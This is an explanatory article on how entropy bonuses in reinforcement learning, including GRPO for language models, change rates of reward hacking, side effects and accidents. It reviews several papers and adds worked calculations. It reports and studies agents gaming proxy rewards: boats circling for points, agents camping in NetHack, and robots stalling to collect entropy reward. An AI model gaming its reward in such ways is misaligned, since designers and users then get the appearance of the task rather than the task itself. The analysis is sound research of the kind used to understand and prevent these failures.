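# Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning and the rate of unintended behaviour

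## What an entropy bonus is and how unintended behaviour is counted

An entropy bonus is a term in the training objective of a reinforcement learning agent that rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. Engineers add it because agents often settle early on a mediocre way of earning reward and stop trying anything else. The bonus may also affect safety. An agent that keeps trying different things has more opportunities to blunder or to find a loophole in its reward, but an agent that settles early can settle on a loophole and stay there. Experiments are needed to tell which effect is larger, and the answer depends partly on how the bonus enters the algorithm and on what researchers count as unintended behaviour.

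### Reinforcement learning and the policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, such as a board position or a camera image, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The steps from start to finish make up an episode. Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count slightly less. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Nobody shows the robot the right movements, so it has to learn them from the rewards alone.

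The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network, which computes a score for every action. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the agent draws its action at random according to them. When the policy is a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and a rollout is one complete attempt at an answer.

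Policy-gradient methods adjust this network directly. When the return beats expectations, the training algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely; when the return falls short, it makes them less likely. The oldest method of the family, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE of 1992, moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

∇θ ln π(a|s) × (R − b)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the agent's action a in state s, and the gradient ∇θ ln π(a|s) is the direction that raises this probability fastest. R is the return that followed the action, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the expected return from that state. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) explain in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that R − b estimates the advantage of the action.

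Training tends to make an agent's actions less varied, as a single update shows. Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of choosing each of four actions, draws the second, and receives a return of 1 against a baseline of 0.25. One update of the scores with a step size of 1 raises the second action's probability to about 41% and lowers the others to just under 20% each. The agent will now draw the second action more often and so reinforce it more often, even if one of the others would have paid better. Researchers call it entropy collapse when this process escalates early in training and removes nearly all variety.

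### Entropy, and what the bonus pays for

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(π(·|s)) = − Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. A policy that takes each of four actions 25% of the time has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, which is the maximum for four actions. If one action is certain, the entropy is zero. A policy that takes one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.97 × 0.030 + 3 × 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.17 nats, and more than four fifths of that comes from the three rare actions.

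The maximum entropy rises with the number of actions. The language model Qwen 2.5 chooses among about 151,643 tokens, according to *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026), so its entropy at a single token could in principle reach 11.9 nats. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, an integral replaces the sum and entropy can be negative. For example, a uniform choice over an interval of width one half has an entropy of about −0.69 nats.

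In its simplest form, training with the bonus maximises

expected return + α × entropy

where α is the entropy coefficient. Papers write the coefficient variously as α, β, τ or c₂. Its size means little until one knows the size of the rewards. Take the 97/1/1/1 policy again and let the favourite action pay 1 and the others nothing. At α = 0.01 the reward pushes the favourite's score up about 22 times as hard as the bonus pushes it down, and the two balance only at α ≈ 0.22. Multiply every reward by ten and the balancing α grows tenfold too. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, make the general point: rescaling the rewards leaves the best policy of ordinary reinforcement learning unchanged, but once entropy is in the objective α has to compensate for the scale.

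Entropy also does not measure whether the variety is good. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, split the entropy of a model's answers into uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, variety among right answers, and variety among wrong ones. They compare two policies that each succeed half the time. The first gives its two kinds of right answer probabilities of 49% and 1%, and its two kinds of wrong answer 25% each. The second gives its right answers 25% each, and its wrong answers 49% and 1%. Both have the same entropy, about 1.09 nats, so an entropy bonus on whole answers rewards them equally, although only the second regularly produces both kinds of right answer. By the same arithmetic, a policy can increase its bonus by varying either its honest solutions or its exploits.

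### Entropy in the loss and entropy as reward

Algorithms apply the bonus in two ways, and the difference matters for behaviour. In one, entropy is a term in the loss, the quantity that each training update minimises. The update becomes

∇θ ln π(a|s) × (R − b) + α ∇θ H(π(·|s))

The return R contains only the task's own rewards. The extra term's only effect is to flatten the policy in states the agent has visited. Three algorithms that recur in the experiments on unintended behaviour use this form of the bonus.

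Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic), which supplies the baseline. It is the synchronous version of Mnih and colleagues' A3C algorithm. They found that adding an entropy bonus improved exploration by discouraging the policy from converging too soon on a poor deterministic one, and they credit the idea to Williams and Peng (1991).

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reuses each batch of experience for several updates and limits how far they can move the policy. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) do this by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%. Their full objective can include an entropy bonus, but they left it out of their tests on simulated robots. Readers therefore can't tell from "trained with PPO" whether α was above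 zero.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for language models, drops the critic and compares each rollout with others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, and only the terms of the objective that don't depend on the reward can change the policy. The objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains no entropy term; Jin and colleagues add one and call the result GRPO-H.

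The other way is to treat entropy as reward at every step. This gives the maximum-entropy objective:

maximise E [ Σₜ ( rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

When entropy is part of the reward, the return includes future entropy, so the agent also learns to reach states where it can act randomly later. For example, an agent might choose between two doors that lead to the same task reward. Only one action works behind the left door, while four work equally well behind the right. An entropy bonus in the loss gives the agent no reason to prefer either door, but an entropy reward with α = 0.1 makes the right door worth up to about 0.14 more. Longer episodes can also increase the return, because each further step adds another entropy bonus.

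Soft actor-critic (SAC), the best-known algorithm of this kind, learns from stored past experience and includes future entropy in its value estimates. In the later version by Haarnoja and colleagues, the experimenter sets a target entropy and the algorithm adjusts the coefficient α during training to meet it, so α need not be fixed within a run.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call the loss term an "entropy cost" and the bonus added to the reward at every step an "entropy reward", and they complain that most papers on entropy regularisation conflate the two. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, call the first version, which ignores how an action affects later entropy, "naive" and the second "proper". They compared the versions in A2C on Atari games at α = 0.01, with three seeds (independent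 repeats of training) per setting, and the proper version scored the same or possibly better. The comparison measured only game score, so it doesn't show whether the two kinds of agent earn their points in the same way.

### Other sources of variety

Three other mechanisms also make an agent's behaviour more varied, and experimenters sometimes change them together with the bonus.

Sampling temperature rescales a policy's scores when it chooses an action, without changing the network's parameters. A temperature of 2 turns the 97/1/1/1 policy into roughly 77/8/8/8, while a temperature of 0.7, which Jin and colleagues use for evaluation, raises the most likely action to more than 99%. An entropy bonus changes the parameters during training, and its effect remains after the experimenter removes it. The two are easy to confuse because Haarnoja and colleagues call α itself the temperature.

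Random exploratory moves override the policy. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent picks a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action it rates highest. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, every action has at least a 2.5% chance of being picked in every state, even where it is disastrous. Mnih and colleagues use this rule in the value-based methods they present alongside A3C. An experimenter can turn off the random moves during testing to see what the agent would choose without them.

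A KL penalty discourages the policy from departing from a reference policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the reference is uniform over n actions, the divergence equals ln n minus the entropy, so the penalty and the bonus differ only by a constant. Schulman and colleagues use this identity in their Atari experiments.

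For language models, however, the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, whose output probabilities are far from uniform. Suppose the reference is a 97/1/1/1 policy. A uniform policy would then earn an entropy bonus of 1.39α but incur a penalty of 2.08β, so the two terms would oppose each other. Like the entropy term, the penalty can be part of either the loss or the reward. In GRPO it is part of the loss, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

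### Proxy reward, true reward and unintended behaviour

The reward that an agent trains on is nearly always a stand-in for what the designer wants. In the dungeon game NetHack, the aim is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, but this happens so rarely that rewarding it alone would teach an agent nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game score, which is called a proxy reward. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents at a 2021 competition learned to camp on the early levels and kill monsters there. The true reward measures what the designer wanted, and researchers can compute it in an experiment but keep it out of training.

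In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Their example is a robot cleaning a house where each of three rooms is truly worth 1. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans the attic beats one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen by 1 to 0 on the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible among robots that follow a fixed cleaning list. But Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies that choose at random are compared, a faulty proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. An entropy bonus therefore cannot make a faulty proxy unhackable and can only change how often training arrives at the bad policies.

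Unintended behaviour comes in four kinds, which leave different traces in the rewards.

A reward exploit is behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing what the designer wanted. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never needed to finish the course, but it scored 20% more than human players on average, according to the account that Dharna and colleagues quote.

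A side effect is damage that the reward does not penalize. A robot rewarded for carrying boxes may smash a vase on the shortest route and still deliver every box, so the proxy reward stays high while the true reward drops.

An accident is a harmful mistake that the agent's training reward also penalises. For example, an agent beside a pool of lava may give the safe step a probability of 99% but still sample the step into the lava, which lowers both the proxy reward and the true reward. Safety gridworlds, small grid puzzles with a hidden score, test for accidents as well as exploits and side effects.

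A wrongly learned goal may only become apparent when conditions change. If the coin in a platform game is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, an agent may learn to run right rather than to get the coin. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent still plays competently but runs past it. This can happen even if the training reward was correct and nothing in the training record looks wrong.

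### Three measures and how they can disagree

The most direct measure is the exploit rate per episode, the share of test episodes in which the agent uses an exploit. Someone must define the exploit in advance, so this measure misses loopholes nobody has thought of.

Researchers can measure the gap between proxy and true reward without such a list. If both are on the same scale, a widening gap shows that the agent is earning proxy reward for something the designer does not value, whether through an exploit or a side effect. The gap does not reveal accidents that lower both rewards equally. It also depends on when researchers measure it. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the two rewards rise together before the true reward suddenly collapses and the proxy keeps rising. Under the maximum-entropy objective, researchers must also leave the entropy bonus out of the proxy total, or the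 bonus itself will widen the gap.

Unintended behaviour can be counted per training run, as the share of runs that end in an exploit. Researchers train the same agent from several seeds and count how many of the final policies rely on the exploit. To do this, they need a threshold for what counts as relying on it.

A hypothetical experiment shows how much these numbers can differ. Ten runs without a bonus and ten with one each play 100 test episodes. Without the bonus, two runs use an exploit in every episode, earning 10 points of proxy reward and no true reward each time, while the other eight never use it. With the bonus, all ten runs use the exploit in a fifth of their episodes, but stray actions keep interrupting it, so it earns only 3 points each time. In all other episodes, proxy and true reward are equal.

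| Measure | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate per episode | 20% | 20% |
| Average gap per episode | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Runs that exploit in most episodes | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs that exploit at least once | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A researcher could use these results to report that the bonus had no effect, cut the problem by 70%, removed it, or spread it to every agent. A company that will deploy one trained model may care most about the two bad runs in ten, since its model could come from one of them. If a single exploit would be catastrophic, the bottom row matters more.

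All of these measures can also make an agent that has learned nothing look good. A policy trained with a bonus so large that it acts almost at random may never complete an exploit, and may show hardly any gap between proxy and true reward because it earns little of either. A low exploit rate is therefore an improvement only if the true reward has not fallen.

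## What theory predicts: fewer precise exploits, more accidents

Without an entropy bonus, the best policy can take the action with the highest expected proxy return every time. If that action is an exploit, a perfectly trained agent exploits every time. With the bonus, the best policy spreads its choices across actions, and the spread is easy to calculate for a single decision. The worked examples use illustrative rewards and coefficients to keep the arithmetic easy; measured exploit rates come from gridworld and language-model experiments.

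### The best policy for one decision

Suppose an agent makes one decision, and action a earns proxy reward r(a). Training with the bonus then maximises

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − α Σₐ π(a) ln π(a)

Adding a sliver of probability to action a changes this total at the rate r(a) − α ln π(a) − α. At the best policy the rate has to be the same for every action, because otherwise moving some probability from an action with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the total. So r(a) − α ln π(a) equals the same constant for all actions, and solving for π(a) gives

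π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/α)

The probability of an action is proportional to exp(r/α), which is the Boltzmann distribution. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their rewards divided by α. No action has zero probability. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) counts this among the defining features of maximum-entropy training.

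In a task with many steps, the expected return after an action replaces r(a). *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives the policy as proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected return, including entropy bonuses from later steps. *MePoly* (2026) lists soft actor-critic among the methods with a policy of this form.

Now suppose an exploit earns a proxy reward of 1.0 and the intended action earns 0.8. At α = 0.1, the odds of exploiting are exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4 to 1, so the agent exploits with probability 0.88. At α = 1, that probability falls to 0.55. If the exploit's true reward is zero and the intended action's is 0.8, the average true reward is zero without a bonus, 0.10 at α = 0.1 and 0.36 at α = 1.

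A small coefficient barely changes the best policy here. At α = 0.01, the value in the Atari comparison by Schulman and colleagues, that policy would choose the intended action only about once in 485 million decisions. Any effect of such a bonus on this exploit would therefore have to come from how it changes the course of training.

### Counting the ways to misbehave

Most tasks have more than one intended action and more than one exploit. Suppose there are ten intended actions with a reward of 0.8 each and still only one exploit, with a reward of 1.0. At α = 0.1, the exploit's probability drops from 0.88 to 0.42, although no reward has changed. With ten exploits and one intended action, the total probability of an exploit is 0.99.

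Together, n actions with reward r receive as much probability as a single action with reward r + α ln n. At α = 0.1, ten such actions are equivalent to one with 0.23 more reward, which just outweighs the exploit's lead of 0.2. The bonus therefore works against precise exploits, which few actions achieve, but does little against exploits that an agent can carry out in many ways.

An entropy bonus can even create exploitation. If we swap the rewards so that the one intended action earns 1.0 and ten sloppy exploits earn 0.8 each, an agent without a bonus would never use the exploits. With α = 0.1, the best policy chooses an exploit 58% of the time.

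The same counting applies to whole rollouts. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) explain that the maximum-entropy objective trains the agent to match a distribution in which a rollout's probability grows with its exponentiated return. In an environment without randomness, the agent can match this distribution exactly. Suppose an exploit with a return of 1.0 requires one exact sequence of ten moves, while the intended task, with a return of 0.8, leaves three of its ten moves free, with four options each. There are then 64 intended rollouts and one exploit, and at α = 0.1 the exploit makes up 10% of the agent's rollouts. Loitering exploits, such as camping on the early levels of NetHack, probably leave far more moves free than the intended task does, so exploiting rollouts would outnumber intended ones.

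Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, gives the argument a formal version. Let N be the number of possible responses and N* the number that earn the highest reward. Once training has converged fully, the bonus can cost the policy at most

α ln(N/N*)

in reward. To see why, consider a policy that spreads evenly over the best responses. It earns the highest reward plus a bonus of α ln N*. The trained policy must do at least as well in total, and its own bonus cannot exceed α ln N, so it can fall short on reward only by the difference. For a language model with 151,643 tokens and responses of 1,000 tokens, ln N is about 11,900. Unless the best responses are extremely numerous, even α = 0.001 puts the limit near 12, which is no limit at all when a correct answer earns 1.

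Shen also ran a small test with 100,000 actions, of which 1, 5, 10 or 15 were optimal. Training with the entropy bonus did better than training without it when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when only 1 or 5 were. Shen proposes calculating entropy only over the tokens the model already rates as most likely, which excludes tens of thousands of nonsensical tokens.

Shen is concerned with lost performance, but "optimal" in this analysis means only earning the highest reward in training. If the rare high-scoring response is an exploit, the bonus suppresses it just as it would suppress a rare correct answer. Designers can rarely tell in advance whether the response will be an exploit or a correct answer, because they would need a list of the exploits.

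### Accidents

Accidents reduce proxy reward, so an agent without a bonus learns to avoid them completely if training goes well. The bonus keeps their probability above zero. If a harmful action is worth 1.0 less than the safe one, an agent with α = 0.1 takes it about once in 22,000 decisions, and the chance of at least one accident in 50 independent decisions is 0.2%. At α = 0.2, the agent takes it about once in 150 decisions, and the chance of an accident in 50 rises to 29%.

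Doubling α thus multiplies the risk by more than a hundred. With three harmful actions instead of one, the chance of an accident at α = 0.2 is 63%. The table compares these accidents with the exploits from the earlier examples.

| α | Exploit share: 1 exploit, 10 intended actions | Exploit share: 10 exploits, 1 intended action | Chance of an accident in 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85% | over 99% | 1 in 10 million |
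| 0.1 | 42% | 99% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 96% | 29% |
| 1 | 11% | 92% | over 99% |

With ten intended actions, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the exploit's share, but an agent that faces the harmful action 50 times per episode then has an accident in more than a quarter of its episodes. If there are ten exploits, the same increase in α barely reduces their share.

Designers can offset the risk by raising the penalty. If the penalty for the harmful action is 2.0 instead of 1.0, the chance at α = 0.2 returns to 0.2%. The penalty doesn't affect how often purely random exploratory moves select the harmful action. Under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1 and one harmful action among four, the chance of an accident in 50 decisions is 72% at any penalty.

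Eysenbach and Levine (2021) show the difference with an experiment in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. An agent had to cross a flat area to the opposite corner and received a large penalty for entering certain regions. The policy from maximum-entropy training kept its entropy low while it passed the penalized regions and raised it in the second half of the episode. When Eysenbach and Levine put a new obstacle in its way, this policy often got around it. A conventional policy with random noise added to its actions could also get around the obstacle, but only by entering the penalized regions.

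So the bonus puts most of its randomness where mistakes do little harm, provided that the reward penalises the harmful ones. If the reward doesn't penalise a side effect such as smashing the vase, the bonus gives the agent no reason to be careful near it, though it also makes the agent less likely to take the route through the vase every time. Some tasks also have hardly any harmless mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that at critical moments in quadrotor flight, only a narrow range of actions keeps the machine recoverable, and small departures encouraged by the bonus can compound over many steps into a crash.

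### Testing can hide the effect

These probabilities assume that the agent draws its actions at random from its policy. But Eysenbach and Levine noted in 2019 that many papers train a stochastic policy under the maximum-entropy objective and then evaluate the corresponding deterministic one, which always takes the same action in a given state.

In the case with one exploit and ten intended actions at α = 0.1, the exploit has a probability of 42% and each intended action just under 6%. The exploit is still the most likely single action, so an agent that always takes its most likely action will exploit in every episode. Testing the agent this way would show no effect from the bonus, even though the same policy exploits in fewer than half of its episodes when it samples.

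For accidents, a top-choice test errs in the opposite direction. It finds none, because the harmful action is never the top choice, while the sampled agent at α = 0.2 has an accident in 29% of its 50-decision episodes. The test also misses the ten sloppy exploits, because the intended action is the single most likely one.

Sampling temperature produces intermediate results. Applying a temperature τ to a policy proportional to exp(r/α) gives one proportional to exp(r/(ατ)), the same policy that training with a coefficient of ατ would produce. At τ = 0.7, the probability of the exploit rises from 42% to 64%. Exploit rates from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same sampling method, and the relevant rate for safety is the one under the method that users will get.

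### Finding exploits during training

The exponential formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. Real agents have to come across a behaviour before they can learn it. Shen notes that a language model that never samples a correct result can get stuck on answers with the correct format but the wrong result.

If a behaviour has probability p in each rollout, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 1,000 rollouts, this is 63% for p = 0.001 and 99% for p = 0.005. The average wait for the behaviour to appear falls from 1,000 rollouts to 200. A bonus can have this effect by changing the policy only slightly. If the behaviour takes three unusual actions in a row, raising the probability of each from 10% to 17% raises p from 0.001 to about 0.005.

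Over 100,000 rollouts, both of these behaviours are practically certain to appear. The difference matters only for behaviours rare enough that training might not find them. One with a probability of one in a million per rollout has a 10% chance of appearing, and a fivefold increase in its probability raises that to 39%.

An exploit can strongly influence a policy update even if it appears only once. In GRPO, if one rollout in a group of 16 finds an exploit that earns a reward of 1 and the other 15 earn 0, that rollout's advantage is about +3.9, more than twice what each successful rollout gets when four succeed.

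Whether earlier discovery is good or bad depends on what the agent discovers. Suppose the agent currently does the intended thing, and the rare behaviour is an exploit that earns more reward. If every run that finds the exploit adopts it, the increase from 0.001 to 0.005 raises the share of exploiting runs from 63% to 99%. If the agent has instead settled for a mediocre exploit, and the rare behaviour is the intended one and earns more reward, the same increase raises the share of runs that switch to the intended behaviour by the same amount. But if the exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour, training doesn't favour switching when the agent finds the intended behaviour, and the agent does the intended thing only as often as the exponential formula predicts.

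Entropy collapse tends to lock in the agent's current behaviour, whether that is an exploit or the intended behaviour. Shen proves that the length of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. A policy with an entropy of 0.01 nats over a whole rollout therefore has a gradient of length at most 0.02, and it barely learns any more. If the agent collapses onto the intended behaviour before it has found an exploit, it is unlikely to find one later because it explores so little.

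Lowering the entropy coefficient α during training separates the two effects. If an experimenter starts with a large α and reduces it to zero, the agent searches widely at first, and by the end the bonus no longer keeps it from choosing the highest-reward behaviour every time. If an exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour, this schedule makes the agent more likely to discover it without making the agent use it less often later.

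### The robustness theorem

A varied policy seems like a sensible hedge against a faulty proxy reward. Eysenbach and Levine formalize this idea in both their papers.

The 2019 paper considers an agent that doesn't know which of several goals is the right one and keeps trying until it succeeds. If it chooses the right goal with probability π on each attempt, it needs 1/π attempts on average. The policy with the fewest expected attempts chooses each goal with probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it is right. If two goals have chances of 80% and 20%, this policy chooses the first two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time, and needs 1.8 attempts on average. An agent that always picks the likelier goal never succeeds in the 20% of cases where the other goal is right. Maximum-entropy training yields the optimal policy if the reward for each goal is half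 the logarithm of its chance of being right. The result assumes that a failed attempt does no harm beyond using up one attempt, so it applies better to searching for lost keys than to driving.

The 2021 paper proves two results for the maximum-entropy objective with α = 1. In the first, an imaginary adversary inspects the policy and replaces the reward function with the worst one in a limited set. Eysenbach and Levine show that, for every policy, the expected return plus entropy equals the return under this worst-case reward, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. The limit on the set depends on the exponential of each reduction in reward, so the adversary cannot reduce any action's reward by much.

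Their example has two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. The best policy takes the first action 73% of the time, and the worst-case reward is 2.31 for both actions. That is higher than either reward the agent trained on, which is odd for a worst case. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) explain in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that this happens because, with plain entropy, the theorem covers only increases in reward and excludes the original reward function.

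They repair this by using the KL divergence from a uniform policy in place of the entropy. The two differ by a constant, so the best policy is the same, but the set of reward changes is more sensible. If Δ(a) is the amount by which the reward of action a falls, the set contains every change for which

average over actions of exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1

in each state. In the two-action example the worst case is now 1.62 for both actions: the first loses 0.38 and the second gains 0.62. The repair also reverses a second odd conclusion, that a larger coefficient might make a policy less robust. On the corrected account a larger α covers more changes.

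*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a related result for a wider class of penalties on the policy. The policy that is best under the penalised objective is also best, without the penalty, for a particular worst-case reward. This guarantees that the agent is competently pursuing some reward function, but not that the designer would endorse that function.

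Eysenbach and Levine's second result concerns the dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to new states. It covers a set of environments whose transitions are similar to those in training, and the size of this set is at least the policy's entropy. Within this set, the adversary can change the transitions a lot in a few states or a little in many. But the guarantee for a given reward holds only if the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward, the logarithm of the original plus a term for how unpredictable the next state is. The original reward must be positive, and the extra term is hard to estimate unless transitions are equally unpredictable in all states.

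Their simulated robots behaved much as this theory suggests. A robot trained under the maximum-entropy objective learned many routes for pushing a puck to a goal and often avoided an obstacle the experimenters added after training, while a conventionally trained robot used a single route and nearly always hit the obstacle. In a peg-insertion task, both kinds of agent coped with small shifts of the hole, only the maximum-entropy agent coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones. When the experimenters moved the puck mid-episode, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the larger displacements.

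The evidence on rewards is weaker. Eysenbach and Levine scored agents on the worst-case reward, r − ln π, in four simulated control tasks, none of which contained an exploit. Only maximum-entropy training did well, but maximum-entropy training maximises the average of that quantity, which is the return plus the entropy, so the test favoured it from the start.

### Why the theorem does not protect against a wrong reward

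The corrected condition leaves the most ordinary kind of faulty reward outside the covered set. Such a reward is right about every action except the exploit, which it rewards too highly. The average of exp(Δ/α) can stay at or below 1 only if some rewards rise whenever others fall. Here one Δ is positive and the rest are zero, so the average exceeds 1 at every value of α.

Adding the same constant to the true reward of every action brings the error within the range the theorem covers, without changing which policies are good. But the guarantee is then very weak. In the first example, the exploit scores 1.0 and the intended action 0.8. If the exploit's true reward is zero, then at α = 0.1 the theorem guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.01. The policy actually gets 0.10, and the intended action would get 0.8.

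The condition also limits any single fall to α ln n, where n is the number of actions. At α = 0.1, this is 0.07 for two actions and 0.24 for eleven. The theorem can therefore cover a reward that is slightly wrong in many places, such as noisy ratings that err in both directions. Neither result covers new starting situations, such as a platform game in which the coin has moved.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find that in many realistic cases the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states, so guarantees that assume a bounded error don't apply. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy wouldn't help either, because the impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues also holds for those policies.

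Laidlaw and colleagues instead start from a trusted base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. In their traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. They prove that a penalty for visiting different states and actions from the base policy puts a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty needs to be.

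An entropy bonus also penalises a policy for leaving a base policy, but that base policy acts uniformly at random. Designers seldom have random behaviour in mind when they write a reward. For example, there is little reason to expect average speed to correlate with commuting time when cars steer and brake at random.

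## When the bonus itself causes the unwanted behaviour

In the examples so far, the designer's reward was at fault. When entropy counts as reward, the training algorithm adds a second reward, and an agent can earn a high total while failing at the task. It can do this by staying where random actions lose little reward or by delaying the end of the episode. An entropy bonus in the loss doesn't reward either behaviour.

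### A chain that the agent avoids finishing

Yu and colleagues call this side effect reward inflation and built a small task to demonstrate it. The agent starts at position 0 in a row of five positions, numbered 0 to 4, and moves left or right at each step. It receives a reward of −0.05 for every step that leaves it short of position 4. Reaching position 4 ends the episode with a reward of zero, so the best plan is to go straight there. An action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers from 0.8 upwards move the agent right. An agent that acts completely at random would therefore need about 9,200 steps on average to reach position 4, but episodes are cut off after 50.

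A uniform choice between −1 and 1 has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With α = 0.2, this earns the agent 0.14 per step, which leaves 0.09 after the penalty. The discount is 0.99, so the value of acting at random indefinitely is

0.0886 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.0886 / 0.01 ≈ 8.9

The sum runs past 50 steps because the algorithm values the last state as if the episode continued after the cut-off. Over 50 steps alone, the total would be 3.5.

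Walking straight to the end earns far less. The agent incurs three penalties and also has to choose its actions precisely. If it chooses only numbers between 0.8 and 1, its entropy is ln 0.2, or −1.61 nats, which reduces its reward by 0.32 at each of four decisions. The last column of the table replaces the entropy reward with a KL penalty for departing from a uniform policy.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Entropy reward | Total | Total with KL penalty |
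|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random indefinitely | −5.0 | +13.9 | +8.9 | −5.0 |
| Walks straight to the end | −0.15 | −1.3 | −1.4 | −2.0 |

The designer would have to set the reward for reaching position 4 above 10, which is 200 times the step penalty, to make finishing the better choice under the entropy reward.

Yu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC) on this task with nine seeds. With α fixed at 0.2, it made hardly any progress, while its estimated return kept rising. When the algorithm could adjust α, the agents eventually learned to finish every time, but they took longer than agents without the problem. An agent gains reward from stalling unless the entropy reward drops below 0.05 per step. For a fully random policy, this requires an α below about 0.07.

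They propose two remedies. SACLite leaves entropy out of the value estimate and keeps it only in the policy update, which turns the entropy reward into a bonus in the loss. SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its running average, so the entropy reward for an ordinary step is roughly zero. Both solved the chain with all other settings unchanged. This failure therefore occurs only when entropy is part of the reward. A bonus in the loss can still make an agent waste steps, but it doesn't reward the agent for them.

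The failure also requires an episode that the agent can end. In a version where position 4 did not end the episode, all three methods reached the optimum and spent 47 of the 50 steps there. The agent now received the entropy reward at every step, so it gained nothing by staying away from the optimum.

Schulman and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2017, when they compared an entropy reward with a KL penalty against a uniform policy in Q-learning on Atari games. The two differ only by a constant per step, but the entropy version scored slightly better than standard Q-learning and the KL version scored worse. They suspect that the entropy version benefited because a positive constant encourages longer episodes. Two runs per game is weak evidence, but the constant can matter a lot, as in the chain, where walking to the end is better than acting at random under the KL penalty.

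When the entropy is negative, the bonus instead reduces the agent's reward at every step, and the agent may end the episode early even though its task is to stay alive.

### Robots that stall or break a safety limit

The same thing happened in a more natural task. A simulated two-legged robot could earn 300 points by walking to a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell. Yu and colleagues trained it with SAC, starting from α = 1 and letting the algorithm adjust the coefficient. After about a million steps of training, the robot began doing the splits and staying on the ground until the 1,600-step time limit, which kept it from falling and let it collect entropy reward. The entropy reward had faded by about 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million. Robots trained with SACLite and SACZero soon stopped doing this.

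This is an exploit by the definitions used for designers' rewards, except that the agent exploited the training method instead of the designer's reward. The bonus can have lasting effects even if it shrinks to almost nothing, because by the time α is small, the agent explores too little to find a better behaviour quickly.

Yu and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to measuring accidents. In six navigation tasks, an agent had to reach a goal while violating safety constraints, such as avoiding obstacles, at most once per 2,000 steps on average. SACLite and SACZero met this limit in all six tasks by the end of training, but SAC had trouble meeting it in the two tasks that involved pushing an object. Stalling can't explain this result, because neither a violation nor a success ended the episode. Yu and colleagues blame the changing size of the entropy reward, which they say made the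 value estimates harder to learn while the algorithm was also adjusting the weight of the safety penalty.

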